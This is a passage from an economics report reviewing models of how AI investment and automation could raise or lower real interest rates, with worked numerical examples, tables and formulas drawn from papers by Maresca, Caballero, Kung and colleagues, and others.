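They separate two attitudes that the earlier formula combined in γ: willingness to shift consumption between years and risk aversion. They set the first so that one percentage point of certain growth adds one point to the interest rate, and their main result uses a value of 3 for the second. Suppose that AI already accounts for nearly the whole economy, and that each year there is a 4 percent chance that consumption jumps by 93 percent. After a jump, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 52 percent of what it is worth today. If risk aversion were 1, this 4 percent chance of a 48 percent loss would reduce the value of a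 safe bond by 1.9 percent and raise the rate by about 2 points. More risk-averse savers give more weight to the years without a jump. With risk aversion of 3, they value the bond as if the chance of a jump were only 1.1 percent, and the rate rises by 0.5 points.

The same caution makes risky assets less attractive. Shares pay off best in a boom, when people are already rich, so investors want a larger reward for holding them. The equity premium, which is the expected return on risky wealth above the safe rate, rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. The total return investors require rises by about 3.7 percentage points, but only a seventh of that comes from a higher safe rate. AI could therefore make capital much more expensive for firms while government bond yields hardly move.

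Those yields might rise by even less than half a percentage point, because faster growth shrinks a government's debt relative to GDP and lenders then ask for less compensation for the risk of default. Wachter and Wachter think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in the United States.

However, none of the half-point rise comes from competition for funds. To explain investment, the paper assumes that investors around the world will supply as much capital as AI firms want at a fixed required return. A separate calculation produces the rise in the interest rate, which occurs because people expect to consume more. Chow and colleagues describe the same mechanism. The paper therefore estimates how much capital firms want, but not how much their demand raises interest rates.

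Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed also expects limited pressure on rates because of consumption. She thinks the natural rate depends more on growth in consumption than on growth in output, and the technology sector accounts for only 7 percent of American consumption, compared with about 15 percent of output. If so, a boom in data centres would affect the natural rate less than an equally large boom in things that households buy.

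### Computing capital and other capital

In *From Servers to Rates*, Melina and Villa (2025) let demand for capital move the natural rate. They extend a standard business-cycle model and fit it to American data from 1980 to mid-2024. Their main change is to separate computing capital (information-processing equipment and software) from all other capital. Computing capital wears out at 5.7 percent a quarter, against 2.5 percent for other capital, and firms find it harder to expand quickly. It combines directly with labour in production, so the model can represent it either as a replacement for workers or as a tool that makes them more useful.

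Melina and Villa then suppose that a technical improvement lets firms get more usable capital from each dollar they invest. If the improvement is in computing, computing investment rises to almost 10 percent above normal, while other investment dips at first as resources move to computing. The natural rate initially falls because households expect higher returns later, so they consume less and save more. As the new capital accumulates, incomes and spending grow, and the rate rises above its starting level.

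An improvement in other kinds of capital produces the same dip and recovery. Investment in that capital rises by only 5 percent, but the effect on the economy is larger because there is much more of it than of computing capital. Annual inflation rises by about 0.24 percentage points at its peak, compared with 0.1 points for computing.

In the supply and demand example at the start of this report, data centres raised the real rate immediately. Savers there reacted only to the current rate, whereas the households in Melina and Villa's model also look ahead to better returns.

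Melina and Villa model an AI boom in which computing investment grows from about 4 percent of GDP in 2024 to either 4.3 or 5.0 percent in 2029. The table gives the average change in the natural rate over the five years, in percentage points.

| How computing capital relates to labour | Investment reaches 4.3% of GDP | Investment reaches 5.0% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Mild substitute, as in the past | +0.01 | +0.02 |
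| Complement | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Strong substitute | −0.02 | −0.03 |

If new servers need more people to make use of them, employment and wages rise, and households spend more from the outset than they would if servers replaced people and wages lagged. Part of the gap in interest rates arises because Melina and Villa hold investment to the same path in every case. Firms are slower to buy servers that require extra staff, so Melina and Villa have to assume larger technical improvements to get the same investment, and those improvements also raise the interest rate.

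The scenarios look small compared with the actual boom. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, capital spending by the five largest technology firms will rise by 1.6 points in two years, from 0.8 percent of GDP in 2024 to 2.4 percent in 2026. The larger scenario adds about one point in five years, though the comparison is rough because the firms' totals include buildings and sites abroad. But if computing capital remains a mild substitute for labour, even a change several times as large as 0.02 would be negligible. In the model, improvements in computing investment account for less than 3 percent of past movements in the natural rate.

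The size of the effect therefore depends mostly on whether AI replaces workers, and data from before AI was widespread can't show whether it will. The result is a problem for the view that transformative AI will raise rates through demand for capital, because AI that can do whatever people can is a strong substitute for labour, and that is the one case in which the natural rate falls.

### A race to own wealth before AI arrives

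In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI replaces human labour completely, yet interest rates rise far more because households compete to own capital before this happens.

Transformative AI arrives in the model at an unknown date. Growth in productivity then jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and machines take over all human work. The wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the machines, and each household's share depends on its wealth on the day AI arrives:

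share of AI labour ∝ (own wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The exponent λ sets how much a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. Suppose there are two households, and one has twice the wealth of the other. If λ is 0, each controls half of the AI labour. If λ is 1, the richer household controls two-thirds, and if λ is 2, it controls four-fifths. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if another gets less.

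Maresca takes the likely arrival dates from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has published forecasts of AI progress, and from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. These are the resulting interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
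|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without a race, the model works much like Chow and colleagues' growth case, and only the 30-year rate rises noticeably. With λ at 1, the one-year rate reaches 10 to 16 percent. Raising λ further, so that wealth matters even more, adds little.

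The interest rate rises because capital now gives its owner both a rental return and a better claim on future AI labour. A bond pays only interest, so its interest has to match both. Suppose a machine costing $100 earns $3 a year after depreciation, and the claim on AI labour is worth another $7 a year. Nobody would lend $100 for less than about $10 a year. If the interest rate were 5 percent, every household would want to borrow and buy machines. In an ordinary growth model, the interest rate equals the rental return on capital. Here, as households accumulate capital, the rental return falls while the interest rate stays high, and the gap between them is wider when AI is more likely to arrive soon.

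This result depends on the assumption that only capital counts towards a household's share. If a dollar of bonds secured as much AI labour as a dollar of machines, lenders would give up nothing, the gap would close, and the interest rate would fall with the rental return. It isn't clear which assumption is more realistic. An investor who holds bonds can usually sell them and buy shares, but may not be able to do so quickly enough or at a reasonable price once AI's arrival is obvious. In Maresca's later paper, the risk-free rate falls to near zero, which also suggests that the results depend heavily on how the model is set up.

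Maresca acknowledges that the predictions about saving are extreme. Households begin by saving about 80 percent of output. Without the race, they would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years by running down its capital. The saving rate could therefore help to tell the two stories apart. The low American saving rate gives no sign of a race, although firms that build data centres may be racing on behalf of their shareholders.

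Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Every household gives up consumption to get ahead, but because they all save the same amount, nobody's share changes. One critic objected that the savings would be useful because they would pay for data centres, bringing transformative AI and higher consumption sooner. The critic also thought the results might depend on treating AI as a rise in productivity, when it could instead add to the supply of labour or capital.

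In reply, Maresca accepts that investment probably affects when AI arrives and says that both mechanisms are likely to be at work, but that the paper was meant to isolate the race and makes no strong claim about welfare. The reply deals with the charge of waste better than with the point about supply. If firms can keep building AI workers after the technology arrives, a household that was poor at that point can still buy some later. Being rich when AI arrives is then worth less, so lenders demand a smaller premium. Maresca leaves a version of the model in which the supply of AI labour can grow to future research.

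### Who gets crowded out

When AI firms bid up the interest rate, the borrowers who drop out are mostly those who buy things that last a long time. Suppose that a buyer borrows the full price of an asset and repays the loan in equal yearly payments over its life. The payment is:

yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the interest rate and n is the asset's life in years. For an asset that costs 100, the payments are:

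| Life of the asset | Rate of 5% | Rate of 6% | Rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, such as a chip | 23.1 | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| 30 years, such as a house | 6.5 | 7.3 | 15.2 |

The chip's buyer must repay 20 a year on average whatever the interest rate, so interest is a small part of the cost. When the rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, the annual payment rises by 29 percent for the chip and 134 percent for the house. At 15 percent, a chip that earns 30 a year is still worth buying, but a house that would rent for 10 a year, comfortably profitable at 5 percent, no longer gets built. Even an increase from 5 to 6 percent raises the payment on the house by 12 percent and the payment on the chip by only 3 percent.

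The formula for desired capital in Wachter and Wachter's paper gives a similar result. With their values for depreciation and required returns, a rise of one percentage point in the required return reduces the stock of AI capital that firms want by about 4 percent and of other capital by about 11 percent.

Owners of short-lived equipment must keep replacing it. To keep $100 billion of five-year chips in service, a firm must buy about $20 billion of new ones every year, compared with a little over $3 billion a year for the same value of 30-year houses. More durable hardware would therefore be valuable. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, calculates that if AI hardware lost two percentage points less of its value each quarter, people would gain as much as from a 0.36 percent increase in consumption.

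Because housing investment is sensitive to interest rates, it also limits how far the rate has to rise. If a small increase leads many builders to postpone projects, it frees a lot of savings for data centres, and total investment need not grow. Technology firms can therefore invest heavily, and builders lose substantial business, with only a modest rise in the interest rate, at least until there is little long-lived investment left to displace.

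## The view that transformative AI could lower interest rates

Fast growth raises the interest rate only if the people who lend expect to share in it. If AI makes shareholders rich and cuts wages, average income can rise quickly while most households expect to earn less. Those households would try to save more, and they might accept almost no interest in return for safety. Another argument is that growth from AI would lower government bond yields, because the extra tax revenue would make governments safer borrowers.

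### Workers who can buy only safe assets

Caleb Maresca makes the first argument in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, AI automates most human labour and annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

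These results depend on a division between households that own shares and households that live on wages and cannot buy risky assets. In Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca explains that the second group saves desperately to protect its purchasing power, and this extra saving pushes the safe rate down to zero. The division is less strict in the United States, but share ownership is so concentrated that most households there depend mainly on their wages.

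A worker who fears automation wants an asset that will keep its value if the job disappears. Shares in AI firms would be ideal, because they would pay most in that event. A worker who can't buy them has to rely on bank deposits and government bonds. These don't gain from automation, but a dollar saved in them is worth more to someone whose wages have fallen, so the worker will hold them even at a very low interest rate.

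The same division helps to explain the large equity premium. The people who would value shares as insurance against automation can't buy them, so only the existing owners hold them. These owners will already be rich if AI succeeds, and they want a high return for taking on more of the same risk.

### An example with two households

Suppose that a worker household earns 60 a year in wages and an owner household earns 40 from capital. Next year AI raises total output by 11 percent, from 100 to 111. Wages fall to 54, and the income from capital rises to 57. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, as in the earlier examples, the formula gives a different interest rate for each household:

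worker: 1% + ln(54 ÷ 60) = −9.5%

owner: 1% + ln(57 ÷ 40) = 36.4%

The worker would lend at any rate above −9.5 percent, and the owner would borrow at any rate below 36.4 percent. If nothing stops them from trading, the worker lends the owner 5.65. Consumption then grows by 11 percent in both households, and the interest rate is 11.4 percent, the same as if the economy were a single saver.

If the owner doesn't borrow, the worker has nobody to lend to, and the rate falls to −9.5 percent, the point at which the worker no longer wants to lend. In practice it would stop falling sooner, because the worker could hold cash or store goods. Inequality therefore lowers the safe rate only if too few people are willing and able to issue safe debt to the worried savers.

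Owners in Maresca's model have good reason to borrow, since shares return on average over 20 percentage points more than the safe rate, but the risk could deter them. An owner who borrows against an income of 57 will be in trouble if AI disappoints and the income stays at 40, and lenders who foresee this will limit the loan. Large firms seem less likely to avoid borrowing. Technology companies already sell bonds to pay for data centres, and although those bonds carry some risk, they give cautious savers something to buy.

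Uncertainty about wages lowers the rate further. Suppose the worker has an 80 percent chance of keeping the full wage of 60 and a 20 percent chance of seeing it halve to 30. The average is still 54, but the worker's rate falls from −9.5 to −17.2 percent, because extra money is worth much more to the worker if the wage halves. *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (2019) proves that, under certain preferences, riskier incomes lower the interest rate in an economy where people can save only in a risk-free bond.

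### Why Maresca's two models disagree

In both of Maresca's models, people fear that AI will take over the work they rely on for income, but the models differ in what those people can buy. In the 2025 model, every household can buy capital, and the amount it owns determines how much AI labour it will control. Bonds give no claim on AI labour, so they have to pay 10 to 16 percent before households will hold them. In the 2026 model, workers can't buy risky assets, so they compete for safe ones and drive the interest rate down.

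The models also differ in who becomes poorer. The households in Maresca's 2025 paper are all alike, so nobody falls behind in the race and they all grow richer at the economy's average rate. This growth raises long-term rates in the usual way. In the 2026 model, workers buy the bonds, and average growth is a poor guide to their prospects.

According to Blockworks, Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A real economy would contain both kinds of household. People racing to own capital would want to borrow, and frightened workers would want to lend to them. This borrowing would supply the safe debt that is scarce in the 2026 model, so even a modest race to own capital could keep the safe rate well above zero.

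Comparing the safe rate with the return on capital can help distinguish the two models. In the race model, the interest rate ends up above the rental return on capital. In the 2026 model, the safe rate is far below the expected return on shares. If AI widens that gap, the evidence would favour the 2026 model, although an ordinary increase in the riskiness of shares would also widen it.

### Shares, transfers and government debt

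In the two-household example, government borrowing might prevent the fall in the safe rate. The table assumes that the owner still doesn't borrow directly. Instead, the government sells bonds, gives the money to the owner and taxes the owner to repay the debt.

| Change to the example | Worker consumes this year | Worker consumes next year | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 54.0 | −9.5% |
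| Worker owns 10% of the capital | 64.0 | 59.7 | −6.0% |
| Worker owns 35% of the capital | 74.0 | 74.0 | 0.9% |
| Worker receives a transfer of 6 next year | 60.0 | 60.0 | 1.0% |
| Worker receives a transfer of 12.6 next year | 60.0 | 66.6 | 11.4% |
| Government sells the worker bonds worth 2.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 0.0% |
| Government sells the worker bonds worth 5.65 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 11.4% |

Owning a tenth of the capital, close to the share of American stocks that the bottom 90 percent of households own, helps the worker only a little. The worker would need to own about 35 percent just to keep their income from falling. If frightened workers could also buy more shares, they would put new savings into those instead of bonds, which would raise share prices and relieve the downward pressure on the safe rate.

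However, owning shares might not protect people enough against losing their livelihoods to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper written by AI agents, argues that investors already use AI stocks as partial insurance against this loss, which makes those stocks more expensive than others. But founders and early investors hold much of the relevant equity, and some of the firms that will profit may not exist yet. If investors can't buy shares in the firms that profit most, even people who own other shares will have a reason to want safe assets.

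Transfers work more directly. In the example, a transfer of about 5 percent of next year's output would bring the safe rate back to 1 percent, and one of about 11 percent would restore the full rate of 11.4 percent. But workers have to expect the money in advance. A government plan to help the unemployed won't reduce workers' saving today if they don't believe it will happen.

Government borrowing supplies the safe bonds that owners fail to issue, but its effect on the interest rate depends largely on who repays the debt. If workers expect to pay the taxes, they will save to meet them, and the new bonds will do little to raise the rate. The government can instead borrow to support displaced workers and tax the owners of capital later, which would increase the supply of bonds and reduce the fear that makes people want them.

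### Growth that makes government debt safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth should lower the yields on US government bonds (Treasuries). The essay presents the findings of their working paper *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI*. Investors in Treasuries rely on future primary surpluses, which are tax revenue minus all spending except interest. When productivity rises, revenue grows somewhat faster than GDP because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because Medicare and Medicaid depend mostly on how many people are old, and Social Security pensions follow wages only until a person starts to claim, and prices after that.

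The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, publishes estimates of both responses. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The deficit widens by $388 billion, less than the difference between the two, presumably because slower growth also lowers the interest rates the CBO expects the government to pay.

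To value the debt, Kung and colleagues start from its market price of $32.1 trillion. The CBO expects deficits for the next 30 years, which gives those years a present value of minus $12.5 trillion. Investors must therefore be counting on surpluses worth $44.6 trillion after that. With an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year, the first figure improves to minus $11.2 trillion and the second hardly changes:

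−11.2 + 44.6 = 33.4

The debt is now worth $1.3 trillion, or 4 percent, more. For a bond with about six years to run, a 4 percent higher price means a yield about 0.7 percentage points lower, which is the essay's main estimate of the effect on nominal yields. With an extra 0.5 points of growth, the debt's value rises by $6.5 trillion, and debt reaches 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent. Uncertainty about growth also helps bondholders in this calculation, because revenue gains more from faster growth than it loses from growth that is slower by the same amount. A spread of half a point either way adds about $0.7 trillion to the debt's value.

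Some of the essay's numbers are inconsistent. Its closing notes put the fall in yields at 1.01 points instead of 0.7. In most places it gives the rise in revenue for a 1 percent rise in GDP as 1.07 percent, but in one place it gives 1.53 percent. *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a study from the German state development bank KfW, uses 1.53 as the long-run figure.

Treasury yields can fall without a fall in the natural rate. Kung and colleagues divide the 1.01-point fall in the nominal yield into three parts. Lower expected inflation accounts for 0.39 points, which doesn't reduce the real yield. Another 0.44 points come from a smaller term premium, the compensation investors want for the risk of lending for a long time. The last 0.17 points come from a higher convenience yield, the interest investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell. The calculation of the gain from 0.1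 points of extra growth assumes that each extra point of productivity growth eventually raises the real interest rate by about a point. Without that rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

The fiscal argument is compatible with the standard view that growth raises real rates. It explains why the yield on one government's bonds might fall anyway, and it works best for modest growth. If each extra 0.1 points of growth lowered the yield by 0.7 points, one extra point would lower it by 7, more than the entire 4.3 percent Treasury yield that Bales uses. Once investors have stopped asking for compensation for fiscal risk, more growth can't lower the yield further in this way. If growth then rose by 9 points, the cross-country estimates of Chow and colleagues would imply that the real rate rises by almost 5 points, and safer public finances could offset only part of that increase.

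Bales assumes a smaller effect, a fall of 0.3 points in the yield for each 0.1 points of growth, and still considers it an extreme case. In his simulations, American debt reaches 185 percent of GDP in 2056 without AI. Productivity growth that is 0.4 points higher reduces this to 139 percent if the yield stays the same, and to 113 percent if it falls as assumed. Much of the improvement would therefore happen even if yields did not fall.

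### How displaced workers affect the budget

Congress could give the extra revenue away. In 2001 the CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion, but tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years, according to Kung and colleagues. AI might also create new costs. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists longer lives, income support for displaced workers, lower average tax rates as income moves from labour to capital, higher interest rates and an arms race in AI. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve think AI could cut the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of the saving.

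The two arguments for lower rates are hard to combine if AI displaces workers. Workers rush into safe bonds if AI threatens their wages and nobody insures them, but the budget improves most if people keep their jobs and pay more tax. In modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the national debt levels off as a share of the economy when productivity grows strongly without mass unemployment. The benefit is smaller when many people lose their jobs and the government supports them. That support would also make workers less anxious to save, so it would weaken both reasons for low yields.

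Frightened savers might not choose Treasuries. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries, whose prices fall on bad fiscal news. The fiscal argument requires AI to make Treasuries more attractive to investors, and the smaller premium leaves more room for that. But if AI disrupted the labour market and the budget together, some savers might prefer insured bank deposits or another country's bonds.

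### PIMCO's forecast and the saving rate

In 2026 PIMCO, a large bond manager, used both arguments to predict that AI could lower neutral rates (another name for natural rates) over the medium term, even if it raises growth in the long run. PIMCO compares AI to a "risk shock" and expects households that fear for their jobs to buy safe assets. It also expects stronger public finances to reduce the term premium. PIMCO is itself an investor, and its bond funds gain when yields fall.

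Central bankers who expect higher rates often point to the late 1990s, when productivity and estimates of the neutral rate rose together. PIMCO thinks the comparison is misleading because computers made office workers more productive and better paid, whereas share prices suggest that a small group of capital owners will receive most of the gains from AI. PIMCO's *The AI Driven Productivity Tide May Not Lift All Boats* adds that labour's share of income rose in those years, and that higher wages and share prices probably contributed to faster inflation in 1999 and 2000. If AI doesn't raise wages, one of the main sources of demand in the late 1990s will be missing.

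PIMCO notes that long-term yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. It estimates that a smaller term premium explains about half of that fall, so at most half reflects lower expected short-term rates. The cause of the fall is unclear. Farboodi suggested to MIT Sloan that investors might expect AI to disrupt the labour market, but her research with Andrews found no evidence that investors had become more uncertain about future consumption.

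The American saving rate is low and, Horwich reports, has generally fallen since AI came to public attention, so it is not evidence that households are saving out of fear. But the national average may not reflect what workers are doing. McKay's rule of thumb implies that the rise in share prices since late 2022 adds between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year, and most of that spending comes from the rich. The national saving rate could therefore fall even if poorer households were saving a little more. Arellano sees caution among people with less wealth and income, especially new graduates.

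Precautionary saving also doesn't have to raise total saving. In the 2019 proof about riskier incomes, people want to save more at any given interest rate, but the rate falls until total saving is back where it started. A low saving rate is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, and the interest rate is a better test. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, note that many estimates of the American natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Fear of automation may have limited that rise, but so far it has not been strong enough to lower the natural rate.

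## The view that rates rise during the boom and fall after it

Demand for AI capital pushes interest rates up and saving by rich shareholders pushes them down, but the two need not happen at the same time. Firms have to pay for data centres before the data centres can make shareholders rich. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), has the fullest model of this sequence. It describes a boom in which investors expect too much from AI. In the July 2026 version, the real interest rate rises while investors pay for new capital. If they have installed enough of it by the time they recognise their mistake, the rate ends up lower than before the boom.

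### Capital that does workers' tasks

In most models, each extra machine earns less than the last because there are only so many people to work with it. Caballero gives firms a second use for capital, which is AI that does workers' tasks:

output = A × (conventional capital)^α × (workers + AI labour)^(1−α)

A is the level of productivity, and α is the share of income that goes to capital before firms use AI, which is one-third in his numerical example. Once firms have enough capital for AI to be worth using, they put two-thirds of each extra dollar into AI and one-third into conventional equipment. Labour and equipment then grow at the same rate, so the return on capital stays constant. The return falls again only when AI reaches a limit set by data, power or how much AI organisations can absorb.

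### Owners who save more as they grow richer

Workers in the model own nothing and spend all their wages. Capital owners care about consumption, but they also value wealth for its own sake, with a strength θ. When their wealth W and consumption c are constant, two conditions hold:

R = ρ − θc

c = RW

R is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience. Owners who already consume a lot would rather add to their wealth than consume more, so they accept a lower return. And since their wealth is constant, they must be spending all the income from it. Combining the two conditions gives:

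R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

If ρ is 5 percent, raising θW from 0.25 to 1 lowers R from 4 to 2.5 percent. Wealth quadruples, but consumption is only two and a half times as high. At 4 percent, these richer owners would want to keep saving, and they stop only once the rate has fallen to 2.5 percent. AI strengthens the effect by moving income from workers, who save nothing, to owners. If θ were zero, the rate would equal ρ no matter how rich the owners became.

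### Share prices and investment

Investment depends on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly firms respond to valuations and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In the example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5 percent a year, so capital stays constant when q is about 1.13. If valuations rise 5 percent above that level, capital grows by 2 percent a year.

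### The low, threshold and high states

The economy can remain at any point where capital pays exactly the return that owners require, and the example has three such points. Caballero chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. They imply the following values, with the low state set to 100 in the first three rows.

| | Low | Threshold | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 111 | 133 |
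| Output | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of output | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Firms use no AI in the low state, because the economy has too little capital, and as much as the limit allows in the high state. An economy just above the threshold can keep growing towards the high state, because extra capital makes owners richer and lowers the return they require, while the return that capital pays holds steady. Just below the threshold, capital pays too little to keep owners investing, and the economy shrinks back towards the low state. Valuations are the same in all three states, so the high state has more capital but each unit of it costs no more than before.

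If investors have accurate beliefs about AI, the economy never leaves the low state. The share prices that would lead to the high state are justified only once capital is abundant, so nobody who judged AI correctly would pay them while capital is still scarce.

### From optimism to correction

The boom begins when investors come to believe that AI capital earns an extra return, which in the example is 5 percentage points a year. The true figure is zero. Share prices jump and firms start to build. Workers save nothing, so the owners have to pay for the construction by consuming less. While consumption is changing, the interest rate follows a longer formula:

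real rate = ρ − θc + growth of consumption

In the low state of the example, the rate is 7 − 4 + 0 = 3 percent. Suppose that owners cut their consumption by 30 percent and expect it to grow by 3 percent a year afterwards. The rate becomes 7 − 2.8 + 3 = 7.2 percent. Owners think that capital also earns 7.2 percent, so they won't lend for less. But they overestimate the return on capital by 5 points, and it actually earns 2.2 percent.

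The extra return never appears, and investors gradually lower their estimate of it. Caballero runs the example with slow learning, where the estimate takes 20 years to halve, and with fast learning, where it takes one year. Capital has to grow by 11 percent to cross the threshold, which would take about four years even if owners consumed nothing. By then, the estimate is still above 4 points with slow learning, and capital crosses the threshold. With fast learning, the estimate has dropped to 1 point, and capital falls short.

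At the start, a belief of just 0.29 points would make the path to the high state possible, and the minimum belief needed shrinks to zero as capital approaches the threshold. But a belief only just large enough would barely raise share prices, and capital would grow too slowly to reach the threshold before the belief faded.

If the correction comes after capital has crossed the threshold, share prices fall to what accurate investors would pay, and those investors are willing to keep the capital in place. The interest rate then settles at 2.6 percent. If the correction comes earlier, share prices crash below their long-run level. Firms no longer replace all the equipment that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to its original size. Owners consume more for a while as investment collapses, so the interest rate dips slightly below 3 percent before returning to it. A fall in interest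 rates after an AI boom would therefore not show that the boom had succeeded.

The paper opens with John Maynard Keynes's view that the construction of 1925 to 1929 enormously enriched the world, even though some of the investment was ill-judged. Whether an AI boom would leave as much behind depends partly on how long the equipment lasts. In the example, more than three-quarters of the capital would survive five years without replacement. Wachter and Wachter put the yearly loss on AI equipment at about a quarter, and at that rate less than a quarter would survive five years.

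### Wages and labour's share

The wage depends on how much conventional capital there is for each unit of labour, counting AI as labour. The wage rises before firms adopt AI, stays flat while they deploy it and rises again once AI reaches its limit. In the example, wages end up about 3.5 percent higher and output 11 percent higher. If the boom fails, wages return to their starting level but never fall below it. The owners bear the losses, because they gave up consumption to buy capital at inflated prices.

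This protection for workers comes from the assumption that firms add conventional equipment in step with AI. If AI added the same amount of labour, equal to about 7 percent of the human workforce, but firms bought no other equipment, wages would fall by about 2 percent under the formula. The model also has no unemployment and only one kind of worker, so nobody in it has a reason to save in case they are replaced.

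### How sensitive the result is

Small changes to the example remove one of the two states. With everything else fixed, both exist only if θ, which is 1 in the example, lies between about 0.89 and 1.08. Below that range, owners' desire to save is too weak to support the high state. Above it, the low state disappears, and investors with accurate beliefs take the economy to the high state without any overvaluation. The low state also disappears if each unit of AI capital does 4 percent more work. A bubble is therefore necessary only when AI is almost productive enough to justify the investment by itself. Transformative AI would presumably be well past that point. The interest rate could still rise and then fall, because owners would still have to postpone consumption, but the timing of a correction would no longer matter.

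The high state is just as easy to lose. In the May 2026 version, Caballero showed that government deficits, wider borrowing spreads or faster obsolescence could each eliminate it by making capital more expensive to fund. The July version omits that analysis, but the same reasoning applies to its example, where adding 0.2 percentage points to the cost of funds would eliminate the high state. The May version mentions an off-balance-sheet financing deal for a Meta data centre that paid at least one percentage point more than Meta's comparable unsecured debt.

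The result also depends on the limit on AI. If the limit were about a third as high as in the example, AI could not make owners rich enough to sustain the high state. If there were no limit, the return on capital would never start falling again, the economy would have no high state to settle in, and wages would stay flat however much capital firms installed. So the model describes a large one-time expansion, after which growth stops. If growth continued, each percentage point of consumption growth would add a point to the interest rate. Half a point of extra growth would cancel the fall from 3.0 to 2.6 percent, unless the desire to save also grew stronger.

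Owners are also the only source of funds in the example, and a 5 percent rise in valuations cuts their consumption by about three-quarters at first. Actual technology firms can draw on foreign savings and on money that would otherwise have gone into housing, so an actual boom of the same size might need a much smaller rise in the interest rate.

Automation can add to saving even if people have no taste for wealth itself. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume a fixed saving rate for each source of income. They ask when savings from capital and AI income can pay for further automation without workers' savings. Suppose owners save 40 percent of their income and workers save 5 percent. Moving $10 billion from wages to profits then adds $3.5 billion to saving, with no change in either group's saving rate. Automation can therefore increase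 the savings available for further automation even when it slightly reduces output.

A lower final return doesn't require unusual savers either. In one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises output and the capital stock, and the larger stock earns a lower return. The simulation compares the economy before and after automation, so it supports the prediction that rates eventually fall but provides no evidence on whether they rise first.

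Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem when the model is applied to bond markets. Andrews and Farboodi document a fall in long-term yields around AI model releases, which Caballero regards as consistent with a low final interest rate. But the optimists in his July model value capital as if their belief will last forever. By his equations, people who permanently expected 5 extra points would expect the interest rate to settle near 5.5 percent. Only someone who foresaw the correction would expect it to settle at 2.6 percent. For that person, a rate of 5 percent for five years and then 2.6 percent for 25 years would leave the 30-year yield at about 3 percent, where it started, and raise the five-year yield by two points.

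### How the argument changed between versions

Caballero added the early rise in interest rates recently. In the first draft, from December 2025, he answered "both yes and no" to the question of whether high AI valuations were a bubble. He developed that answer in the January 2026 version, where he argued that investors who share the same optimism push up share prices, the investment that follows makes those prices correct, and only a loss of confidence can stop the process. The table compares the January version with the July one, again using values implied by the parameters.

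| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' optimism | Justified if everyone keeps it | Mistaken, and fades |
| Real rate early in the boom | Almost flat, then falls | Rises |
| Real rate, low state to high state | 1.4% to 0.5% | 3.0% to 2.6% |
| Workers' share, low state to high state | 67% to 46% | 67% to 62% |
| Gain in output | 72% | 11% |
| AI labour relative to human labour | 46% | 7% |

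In the January version of Caballero's paper, owners' consumption depends only on their wealth, but in the July version they consume what is left of their income after paying for investment, so a boom has to squeeze their spending. The May version was the first to describe a "two-stage transition", but in its first stage the rate stayed above its final level rather than rising. By June, Caballero had concluded that accurate pricing would not take the economy out of the low state and that the boom needed a temporary overvaluation.

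In all the versions, a successful boom ends with lower rates because owners grow richer and save more. The versions differ on the early phase, so the predicted rise in rates is less secure than the predicted fall. In January, Caballero called the work "a possibility argument" and did not claim that current valuations were fully consistent with it.

### What the model lacks

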